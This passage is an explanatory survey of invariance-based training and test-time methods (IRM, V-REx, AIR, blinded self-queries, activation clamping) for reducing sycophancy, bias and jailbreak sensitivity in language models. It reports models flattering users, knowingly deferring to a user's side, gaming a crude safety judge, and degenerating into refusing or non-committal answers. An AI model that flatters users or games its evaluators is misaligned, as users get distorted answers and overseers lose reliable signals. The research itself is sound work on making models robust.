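The two-level problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. They fix w at the number 1, let Φ be the whole predictor, and minimize

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative shows whether scaling all of the model's outputs up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, w = 1 is not the best classifier there, and the penalty is positive.

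The main experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses images of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but it is flipped at random in 25 percent of images. Each digit is then colored red or green, so that the color matches the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and only 10 percent in the test environment.

With the label coded as +1 or −1 and half the squared error as the loss, a predictor that outputs c or −c depending on the color has its lowest error at c = 0.6 in the first environment and c = 0.8 in the second. At c = 0.7 the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is positive, and only c = 0 makes it zero in both environments. A predictor that uses the digit's shape instead has its lowest error at c = 0.5 in both environments, where the penalty is zero.

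| Accuracy | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 performs nearly as well as a model trained without the colors. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the experiment favored IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

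### Populations and single inputs

IRM needs data from several environments but no record of Z, while the penalties of Veitch and colleagues need only one dataset, with Z recorded. IRM's constraint applies to averages over each environment and counterfactual invariance applies to individual inputs, so a model can satisfy either condition without satisfying the other.

Suppose raters in every environment prefer responses that agree with the user, and prefer them equally strongly. Agreement then predicts their choices equally well everywhere, so IRM cannot distinguish this shared sycophantic preference from a true relation and does not remove it. A reward model trained with IRM can therefore still depend on the user's opinion.

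Conversely, a classifier can violate IRM's constraint even though genre never affects its predictions. The earlier classifier ignores a film's genre and labels 90 percent of positive reviews and 10 percent of negative ones as positive. If 80 percent of the reviews in one environment are positive, 97 percent of those it labels positive are in fact positive. If only 20 percent are positive in another environment, that share falls to 69 percent. The classifier violates the constraint because the probability that a review it labels positive is positive differs between the two environments.

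The IRM constraint most resembles the fairness criterion of calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in each group. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating groups of people as environments.

### Kinds of pressure as environments

For a language model, an environment might be a kind of pressure, such as flattery or a claim of authority, or a kind of framing, such as role-play. IRM's stated goal is to minimize the worst error over all possible environments, including unseen ones. This goal suits an adversarial setting well, because an attacker who chose the environment could not cause more error than that worst case. It is much less clear whether training on a few environments achieves this goal.

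Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze data with invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the observed data is a linear function of these features and the model's representation is also linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

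For example, suppose length and flattery both predict which response raters choose, and are equally noisy. Length has strength 1 and flattery strength 3 in one dataset, and the strengths are reversed in another. The sum of the two cues has strength 4 in both, so IRM can keep it. In a new dataset where each cue has strength −1, a higher sum predicts that raters will reject the response. A third training dataset with strengths 2 and 5 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its strength there is 7.

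The result is worse without linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs like those in the training environments, and uses all features elsewhere. With many environmental features, its penalty is almost zero. In any environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input, and if the environmental correlations reverse there, it is almost always wrong. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Still, it fits a familiar failure, in which a model refuses every jailbreak it was trained on but complies with a new one. Training on the whole range of environments would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well then.

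Nobody can list all the environmental features of "pressure", so a developer can't know how many kinds of pressure to train on. Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two environments can be enough to identify the invariances of a whole family of environments. This holds if the family varies with some parameter and the probabilities are analytic functions of it (a strong form of smoothness), at least when there are finitely many possible inputs and labels. The colored digits meet this condition, with the reliability of color as the parameter. Continuity alone is not enough, even with infinitely many training environments. Prompts that differ only in how confident the user sounds might come close to an analytic family, but a new jailbreak is unlikely to belong to one.

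An attacker can also change relations that IRM treats as fixed, such as the link between the phrase "for my chemistry class" and harmless intent.

### Errors that cancel

Even with enough environments, the practical penalty can fail to rule out a predictor that is not invariant. Kamath and colleagues show this with a version of the colored digits whose input is two bits, one for shape and one for color. Shape gives the wrong label 10 percent of the time. Color gives the wrong label 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error, on which always answering 0 scores 0.5.

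| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalized predictor relies on color more than the ordinary one does. It outputs 0.96 when shape and color both indicate +1, and 0.29 when shape indicates +1 and color indicates −1. The correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The outputs are too far from zero when the cues agree and too close to zero when they disagree. Scaling all outputs up would worsen the first error and reduce the second by the same amount, so the derivative is zero in both environments.

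The method picks the same predictor no matter how many environments the developer adds, as long as color predicts the wrong label less than 28 percent of the time in each. Increasing λ makes the predictor rely more on color. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on actual images, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

Sampling error causes a different problem: no useful predictor is exactly invariant in a finite dataset, because even the true relation differs slightly between samples. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing error rates of 25 percent to values such as 24.5 and 25.5 percent. With an unlimited penalty, the method then chose the predictor that always answers 0. A language model trained this way could end up answering every question with "I can't say".

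### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether IRM and similar methods help. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven image datasets, and each time held out one environment for testing. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best earlier results. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists later results from the same benchmark for six of the datasets. IRM averaged 70.6 percent accuracy and ordinary training 70.9. Even on the colored digits, IRM scored 52.0 percent, compared with 51.5 for ordinary training. These figures average over which environment is held out, so they are not directly comparable with the original 66.9 percent, but they show no similar advantage for IRM.

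Choosing λ is part of the difficulty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because the developer has no data from the test environment. This gap is serious when there is an adversary, since performance on known attacks is weak evidence of performance on the next one. One option they describe is to hold out each training environment in turn and choose the settings that work best on the held-out environments. For language models, this would mean holding out whole kinds of pressure, such as every claim of authority, instead of random prompts. It assumes that new pressures will resemble the old ones about as much as the old ones resemble each other, but attackers have a strong incentive to find pressures that don't.

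Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRMv1 works better when the misleading correlation varies more between environments. A developer who writes the prompts can arrange this, for example by making the user's suggestion right 90 percent of the time in one environment and 10 percent in the other. But if the two environments are the same size, the suggestion is right half the time overall, so even ordinary training on the combined data wouldn't reward the model for following it. IRM is most useful when the developer can't control the data in this way.

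*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) supports this with an experiment on language models. It used a variant of IRM in which each environment has its own output layer and the model averages the layers' predictions. Training alternates between environments, each time updating that environment's layer and the shared part of the model. To reduce gender bias, Peyrard and colleagues used ordinary text as one environment and text with the gendered words changed as a second. Their method beat ordinary training when the second environment was less than 80 percent as large as the first. Above that, the two methods were indistinguishable. As Peyrard and colleagues put it, the choice of environments defines which correlations count as spurious, so a developer who uses IRM still decides what the model should ignore.

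### Equal rewards across groups

V-REx, a simpler relative of IRM from Krueger and colleagues, penalizes differences in error between environments:

average of Rᵉ + λ · variance of Rᵉ.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to the V-REx penalty. V-REx also imposes a different condition from IRM's. If one environment is noisier than another, even the ideal predictor makes more errors in the noisier one, and V-REx penalizes it for the difference.

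Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied this penalty to preference training in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They had no labeled environments, so they trained a classifier to divide the model's responses into two groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible. They then trained the language model to increase its average reward while reducing the variance between the groups. They also kept the model closer to its starting point on the higher-scoring group, to discourage it from exploiting the reward model there.

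On prompts from a harmlessness dataset, human judges preferred the resulting version of Llama 2 7B to a conventionally trained one in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the conventional one in 25.8 percent, and the rest were ties. Most of the benefit came from the variance penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, removing the penalty reduced wins from 40.4 to 31.1 percent and raised losses from 25.9 to 30.1 percent.

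These gains are evidence of better training on difficult prompts, but weak evidence about sycophancy. The two groups turned out to differ in difficulty rather than in whether the prompts contained pressure. If the reward model overrates agreement, a model that flatters everyone can get the same high reward in both groups.

### A frozen anchor

Applied to safety training, V-REx has another flaw, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, identify and try to fix. They present each task in several contexts. Some are multiple-choice or true-false questions, which a simple rule can grade. Others are open-ended, such as a harmful request inside a jailbreak template, and need a language model as judge, which the trained model may learn to fool. They call the first kind the anchor. With Rₐ and Rₒ for the risks (expected reward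 with the sign reversed) in the anchor and open contexts, V-REx minimizes

½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)².

Suppose the anchor's risk is 0.1, the open context's is 0.5, and λ is 5.

| Case | Anchor risk | Open risk | Average | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Anchor gets worse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Open context improves | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

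Tripling the anchor's risk lowers the total, even though the model hasn't improved at anything. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap (here 1/0.4 = 2.5), provided training can raise the anchor's risk without affecting the open context. Reducing the open context's risk would lower the total further, but may be much harder.

Their remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), replaces the penalty with

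λ(Rₒ − R̄ₐ)²,

where R̄ₐ is the anchor's current risk, which each training step treats as a constant. In the example, the penalty pulls the open risk down toward 0.1 and exerts no pull on the anchor. The anchor can still get worse as a side effect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because both contexts use the same model.

The penalty also applies when the open-ended responses score better than the anchor, and it then pushes their scores down on the assumption that the model has exploited flaws in the judge. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The model given ordinary training learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safe according to a stricter judge, while the model trained with AIR became safer. However, AIR would also penalize a model that really is better at open-ended answers than at multiple-choice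 questions.

Like consistency training, AIR uses a trusted prompt, the anchor, to correct the model's behavior on another prompt. But AIR matches the level of reward rather than the answer itself, and a rule has checked the answers to the anchor. This reduces the risk of copying a bad answer from the anchor.

### What the reported gains measure

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. They report group accuracy, the share of tasks where the model gets every variant right. The "new" prompts in the table come from different generating models and construction methods than the familiar ones.

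| Group accuracy | GRPO alone | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Moral reasoning, familiar prompts | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics, familiar prompts | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Safety, new prompts | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning, new prompts | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, new prompts | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

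V-REx did the most damage on familiar safety and moral prompts and much less in mathematics, where a rule can check most of the variants. The analysis of the flawed penalty predicts this pattern.

The paper's headline figures for AIR are a 12.71% gain in group accuracy and a 33.49% gain in "out-of-distribution consistency". Both are percentage-point gains in group accuracy over GRPO alone, averaged over the three domains. The first is for familiar prompts and the second for new ones. When Wang and colleagues added AIR to GSPO, a related method that did better than GRPO on new prompts, the gains were 18.69 and 24.55 points. Group accuracy changes more than ordinary accuracy because one wrong variant makes the whole task count as a failure. Adding AIR to GRPO raised the share of individual new prompts that the model got right by about 13 points, from 72.7 to 85.8 percent.

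The improvement is large by either measure, but the safety tasks come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so those scores don't measure whether the model also refuses more harmless ones. The new prompts are also a fixed set, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. With GRPO and AIR, the model still failed on at least one variant of 39 percent of the new safety tasks.

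## Enforcing invariance at the time of answering

A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model usually can't retrain the model and controls only the text it sends and how it uses the replies. The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore whatever should not affect its answer, but this often fails. In *THESIS-MoE* (2026), telling three open models to answer objectively increased the influence of the user's opinion by 29, 8 and 24 percent. More elaborate methods rewrite the input, run the model more than once or adjust its internal activations as it answers, without changing its weights.

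### Equal on average, unequal for one person

Counterfactual augmentation can also run at the time of answering. A language model rewrites each input with a randomly chosen value of the protected attribute, and the predictor receives only the rewritten version. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2025) shows that this can equalize groups without treating individuals equally.

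For example, suppose a model guesses from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse, and says "surgeon" whenever the text says the person "leads" a team. Half of the men and half of the women lead one. Biographers write "leads" about every man, whether or not he leads a team, but they write "assists" about women who don't lead.

Take a woman who doesn't lead a team. Half of the random rewrites keep her a woman and keep the word "assists". The other half make her a man and change the word to "leads", so the model guesses "surgeon" with probability 0.5. If the same person had been a man, the original text would have used "leads", and the rewriter could not have determined whether he actually led a team. Rewrites as a man would keep "leads", while rewrites as a woman would use "leads" or "assists" equally often. The probability of "surgeon" would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 =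 0.75.

A woman who does lead a team gets "surgeon" every time, so women average 0.75, the same as men, but the first woman's result still depends on her gender. More rewrites would only make the estimates of 0.5 and 0.75 more precise. This is the abduction problem again, because the rewriter has to infer a hidden background from the text, and the text reveals less about men.

Cotta and Maddison therefore add a measurement, S, that records part of this background. A prediction Ŷ has stratified invariance to an attribute Z if

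P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s) for all z, z′, s and y.

If S is a constant, only the overall averages have to match. If S records whether the person leads a team, the rewriter can use it, and the woman in the example gets 0.5 in both worlds. If S captured everything in the background that affects the prediction, the condition would be counterfactual invariance.

Cotta and Maddison prove that random rewriting achieves stratified invariance under two assumptions. The text and S together must reveal the original value of Z, and the rewriter must sample accurately from the ways the text could have read if Z had been different. They call the second assumption their strongest, because training data rarely contains both versions of the same person's text.

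Stratified invariance, unlike counterfactual invariance, can sometimes be fully tested in ordinary data. If S accounts for every non-causal association between Z and the prediction, stratified invariance holds exactly when the prediction is independent of Z given S. This independence condition is equalized odds when S is the true label, and demographic parity when there is no S.

### Out-of-context prompting

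Cotta and Maddison's practical version has the language model do its own rewriting. For the biographies, where S is the occupation itself, it works as follows:

1. The model guesses the occupation from the original text.
2. It rewrites the text to hide the person's gender, including names and pronouns, while keeping the text consistent with the guessed occupation.
3. A random draw picks male or female, and the model rewrites the text again to include that gender.
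4. The model predicts the occupation from the new text.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, usually three, the majority prediction wins.

The first step is a weak point because, if the initial guess depends on gender, the rewritten text can carry that dependence into the final answer. Cotta and Maddison acknowledge that the guarantee then applies only to people with the same guessed S, not the same true S.

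The tests covered three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, on nine combinations of task and attribute. The measure of bias was the largest gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions, among people with the same true S. Out-of-context prompting reduced this gap in 23 of the 27 cases. The best of six instructions to avoid bias reduced it in 14, and asking the model to reason step by step reduced it in 13. Average scores for predictive performance changed by no more than 0.05.

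The size of the improvement varied widely. When models judged whether comments about Muslims and Christians were toxic, the gap fell from 0.34 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.18 to 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.24 to 0.22 for Llama. Each test used only 200 examples, and the gaps on this task come in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 comments per group and label. Llama's improvement could come from a single comment. The consistency of the improvement across 27 cases is better evidence than the result in any one case.

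In a separate experiment with invented people, Cotta and Maddison could check individuals directly. A model told that someone likes koalas may guess that the person's favorite food is eucalyptus. Giving the rewriter more of each person's background generally made the guesses depend less on such details, though not at every step, and never made them fully independent.

### Pretending not to know

Rewriting would be unnecessary if a model could work out what it would have said without the biasing fact. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 can do this. Their first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, where "yes" was always the favorable answer. They wrote each scenario for every combination of two genders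 and four races, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each that left out both attributes and used "they" as the pronoun.

The response is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows the average distance between a model's response to the full prompt and its response to the blinded one.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
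| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Without any instruction, the distances correspond to a change in the odds by a factor of about 4 for Qwen and 47 for GPT-4.1. The experiment has no control with an equally large but irrelevant edit, so some of this change may come from the new pronouns rather than the missing information.

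Every instruction increased the distance, and asking the models directly to simulate ignorance increased it most. Yet the instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, and when the models could see the redacted copy, neither race nor gender had a statistically significant effect. Both results are possible because the instructions also shifted responses for everyone, usually toward "yes". Counterfactual invariance requires only that all groups get the same answer, while Christian and Mazor also require that it be the answer the model would have given without the information.

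Averages again hide reversals in the direction of bias. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 with no instruction and women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender.

These failures may be partly due to the format, which required the models to answer in one word without reasoning first. In *SWAY*, worked examples reduced most sycophancy scores on debate questions to near zero. They take the model through five steps: it identifies what the user's wording suggests, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, states what it would say if it ignored the user, and then answers. But the study didn't measure how far these answers were from blinded ones, so the model may still have been wrong about what it would have said without the user's suggestion.

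### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a language model can query a copy of itself that was never given the fact. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns the reply.

When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called the tool in only 30 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 24 percent. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it. Their redactions were also imperfect. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either explicitly in a call, but a third of its calls still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78 percent of Qwen's. Some calls also left out the question.

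To test whether the models would use a blinded answer when they didn't have to obtain it themselves, the researchers then gave them answers to correctly redacted prompts. Both models mostly adopted these answers. Their responses were closer to the blinded ones than when they received no instruction, and no significant bias for or against a group remained.

The second experiment applied the same design to sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, with an account from each party. Every prompt contains both accounts in full and asks which party is right. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" change between the two prompts in a pair, so the user's identity gives no information about who is right. The test also doesn't need a correct answer to each dispute.

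Labeling a position as the user's own raised its log-odds by an average of 16.1 in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 with every instruction tested. In GPT-4.1, "Do not be sycophantic" changed the shift to −5.9, meaning the model favored the other party, while the other instructions reduced it to between 2.5 and 6.6.

The models rarely consulted a copy on their own in these disputes. The researchers again supplied the blinded answers, this time from prompts that called the parties "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced sycophancy far more than any instruction had, but some remained. Qwen accepted the blinded answer 94 percent of the time when that answer favored the user and 89 percent when it didn't. GPT-4.1 accepted it 83 and 76 percent of the time, respectively.

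Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The gap shows that the user's label still influenced the models even when they had an unbiased answer. It doesn't establish intent, because a model that simply combined the influences of the label and the blinded answer would produce the same gap. A developer can avoid the problem by returning the blinded answer directly instead of letting the first model decide whether to accept it. If the first model does decide, the redacted prompt and the reply at least provide a readable record of every override.

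### Changing activations without new weights

Prompts and tools work on any model, including one a company can reach only through an interface. A developer with access to a model's internals can instead intervene on its activations. *CAUSM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this by adjusting attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

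Their causal graph divides a prompt into the user's preference and general knowledge. It implies that the correct answer is independent of the preference, given the right internal representation. To find that representation, they freeze the model and learn a weight for each head by minimizing

L(p) + γ |L(p) − L(p̄)|,

where L is the prediction error, p is the text that expresses the preference, p̄ is the replacement text that changes the error most, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They then select the heads most closely related to sycophancy and shift their activations to counteract the preference.

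The method raised the truthfulness of Llama 2 7B from 40 to 48 percent on average, and from 23 to 33 percent for the worst type of suggestion, on questions where the user tentatively endorsed or rejected a right or wrong answer. Because the test includes correct suggestions, a model can't succeed just by contradicting the user. With the same settings, the method raised average accuracy on a different set of trivia questions from 47 to 62.5 percent.

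The graph treats everything the user believes as uninformative, so the method may also suppress updating on good evidence from the user. The experiments don't include such evidence, so they can't rule this out. The possibility is serious because Shapira and colleagues found that removing weights involved in sycophancy also weakened updating from credible sources.

### Copying the answer from a neutral run

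Yang and Yeung, who tested models against a source that is right half the time, also developed an intervention meant to keep models updating on evidence. In their benchmark, the same disagreement counts as evidence or pressure depending only on how reliable the prompt says its source is. Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities, so no one has to judge whether a particular sentence sounds like evidence.

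The intervention, called a clamp, runs the model twice. The model first reads a neutralized prompt, which omits the pressure but keeps any reliable evidence, and the researchers record its activations in some late layers. The model then reads the original prompt while the researchers overwrite the part of its activations that carries the answer with the recorded values.

To find that part, they copied portions of the activations from one run into another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. Sixteen directions, out of the thousands in each activation, turned out to carry most of it. If P is the projection onto these directions, h the activation in the second run and h₀ the recorded one, the clamp replaces h with

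h + P(h₀ − h).

Everything outside the 16 directions stays as it was. The full version of the clamp overwrites the whole activation in those layers.

The table compares the share of cases in which Qwen2.5 7B resisted pressure with the share in which it updated on reliable evidence.

| Method | Resist | Update |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Steering with a fixed vector | 0.53 | 0.57 |
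| Fine-tuning on resisting only | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Two-run clamp, 16 directions | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Two-run clamp, full | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-run version | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to resist pressure even when it was worded differently from the training data, but also never to change its answer. This is a more extreme form of the damage Ma and colleagues found when they trained models only on pressure. Fine-tuning on both goals could match the clamp on familiar prompts, but the model showed signs of having memorized the prompts' templates.

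The full clamp's perfect scores are not very surprising, because it transfers the model's answer to a neutral prompt that contains the reliable evidence and none of the pressure. A model that handles the neutral prompt well has already given the right answer, so returning the answer from that first run should score about the same. Yang and Yeung describe the result as an upper bound rather than a finished solution. The result does add evidence that the answer occupies a small, replaceable part of the late activations, which could let a developer hold the answer constant while the rest of the reply still responds to the user.

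The controls support this, since copying activations from a different question left resistance at 0.33 to 0.38. Overwriting activations is therefore not enough by itself. The clamp also worked when the prompt gave a track record, such as eight correct answers out of ten, instead of a numerical reliability.

They then tested three models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The models gave in to insistence 58 to 90 percent of the time without the clamp and never with it. When a reliable correction competed with the user's wrong suggestion, the clamp raised the share of corrections the models accepted from 62 to 84 percent, from 57 to 68 percent and from 73 to 87 percent. Only about a third of these corrections contained a worked solution, and the rest gave only the answer.

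The one-run version replaces the neutral run with a small component trained to correct the activations using only the original prompt. In a test on only 50 cases, it kept almost all of the updating but lost about a quarter of the resistance. These results all come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models. The two-run version also works only if someone can write a neutral prompt.

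### Deciding what to remove

Writing that prompt requires separating permitted from forbidden content, as each of these methods does in some form. The separation is easy in the roommate dispute, where "my side" is only a label. It is much harder for "I'm a doctor, and I think it's B." Path-specific fairness would require blocking only the forbidden route from this statement to the answer, but any deletion that blocks that route also blocks a permitted one.

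A partial solution is to attribute the opinion to a third party in the neutral prompt, as in "A doctor thinks it's B." This keeps the information about reliability and removes the user's stake in the answer. It would not correct a model that trusts doctors too much in general, and the claim to be a doctor might still be false.

Deleting race or gender can leave proxies behind, as it did for the car insurer. A loan application that omits race may still include a name or a neighborhood. Christian and Mazor's scenarios avoid this because their texts differ only in the attributes, while real applications differ in other ways too. Out-of-context prompting also has the model hide indirect references, which risks removing details that should affect the answer.

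None of these experiments tested refusals, where the neutral prompt is even harder to define. Given the request for a film scene about a phishing scam, the rewriter would have to decide whether the film context changes how the answer is likely to be used, which is the same judgment the model needed to make.

The methods also multiply the computation needed for each answer. Out-of-context prompting with three rounds and a guessed S takes ten calls to the model, and Cotta and Maddison used a single round with GPT-4 Turbo to save money. Consulting a blinded copy takes one run to write the redacted prompt, one for the copy to respond, and one for the final answer. The clamp takes two runs and requires access to the activations. The extra computation is easier to justify for a loan decision than for casual conversation. A developer who can change the weights can instead train the model once to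 give its neutral answers to the original prompts, as consistency training does.

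## Which fairness impossibility results carry over

The methods described so far assume that an invariant model is worth having. Fairness researchers have proved that some fairness requirements conflict with one another and that others lead to worse decisions. If the same conflicts applied to language models, a developer would have to give up some other property, such as calibration, to get sycophancy resistance or refusal stability. Whether they apply depends on the premises of each proof.

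### Groups with different base rates

The best-known results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true, because when groups reoffend at different rates, equally accurate labels guarantee unequal error rates.

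The argument works for any yes-or-no decision, including a refusal. It uses four quantities:

- p, the prevalence or base rate, is the share of requests that are harmful.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the model's refusals that concern harmful requests.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model grants.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

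Out of N requests, the model rightly refuses Np(1 − FNR) and wrongly refuses N(1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong refusals to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and FNRs, the FPR would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

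For refusals, suppose a model receives 1,000 requests from each of two groups of users. In group 1, 500 of the requests are harmful, compared with 100 in group 2. PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups. The FPR is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent in group 1 and 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 2.2 percent in group 2. A harmless request from group 1 is therefore nine times as likely to be refused as one from group 2, even though refusals are equally likely to be justified in both groups.

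Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for harmful cases in both groups, and the same average score for harmless cases in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

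Let x be the average score of harmless requests and y the average score of harmful ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. This gives y = 1 − x in group 1 and y = 1 − 9x in group 2. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

### The same request from different people

These theorems constrain averages over groups, and a model can obey them while treating any given request in the same way whoever sends it. Kleinberg and colleagues in fact assume a rule of this kind, which sees a person's features but not the person's group. The refusal rates in the example could come from a model that sees only the text:

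| Kind of text | Share harmful | Sent by group 1 | Sent by group 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 500 | 100 | Refuse |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 500 | 100 | Grant |
| Plain | 0% | 0 | 800 | Grant |

Changing the sender never changes the decision, but the model still wrongly refuses 20 percent of group 1's harmless requests and 2.2 percent of group 2's, because group 1 sends more alarming texts.

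The theorem is even less restrictive for rewording. Here the original requests are one group and their paraphrases are the other. If the paraphrases don't change the likely use, both groups have the same base rate, which is one of the theorem's two exceptions.

Invariance to the sender's identity conflicts with calibration within groups when identity predicts harm beyond what the text reveals. Suppose security professionals and other users send the same request for attack code equally often, and 10 percent of the professionals and 50 percent of the others intend harm. A model that ignores identity must give both groups the same estimate. The best single estimate is 30 percent, which is right on average but too high for professionals and too low for the others. A model calibrated within each group must estimate 10 percent for professionals and 50 percent for the others, so its estimates depend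 on identity.

Refusal stability doesn't require invariance here, because the likely use differs between the groups. But a developer may still want invariance if the identity is a nationality or a religion, and would then have to accept a miscalibrated estimate of harm.

### Users of different reliability

The identity also applies to sycophancy, with the user's claim in place of the request. Let p be the share of users' claims that are true, and let PPV be the same share among the claims the model accepts. FNR is the share of true claims the model rejects, and FPR is the share of false claims it accepts.

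Suppose experts are right 90 percent of the time and novices 50 percent, and the model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.95 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.05 for both groups. Out of 1,000 claims from experts, the model accepts 855 of the 900 true ones and 45 of the 100 false ones. Out of 1,000 from novices, it accepts 475 of the 500 true ones and 25 of the 500 false ones. It therefore accepts 45 percent of experts' false claims but 5 percent of novices'.

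A benchmark in which the user is always wrong measures only this last pair of figures. It would score the model as nine times as sycophantic toward experts, even though a claim the model accepts is equally likely to be true whichever group it comes from.

A developer could instead make the error rates equal. A model that checks each claim against its own knowledge, and ignores who made it, might accept 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones from both groups. Of the claims it accepts, 99.4 percent of those from experts and 95 percent of those from novices would then be true. This violates equality of PPV, but no one seems to have reason to complain.

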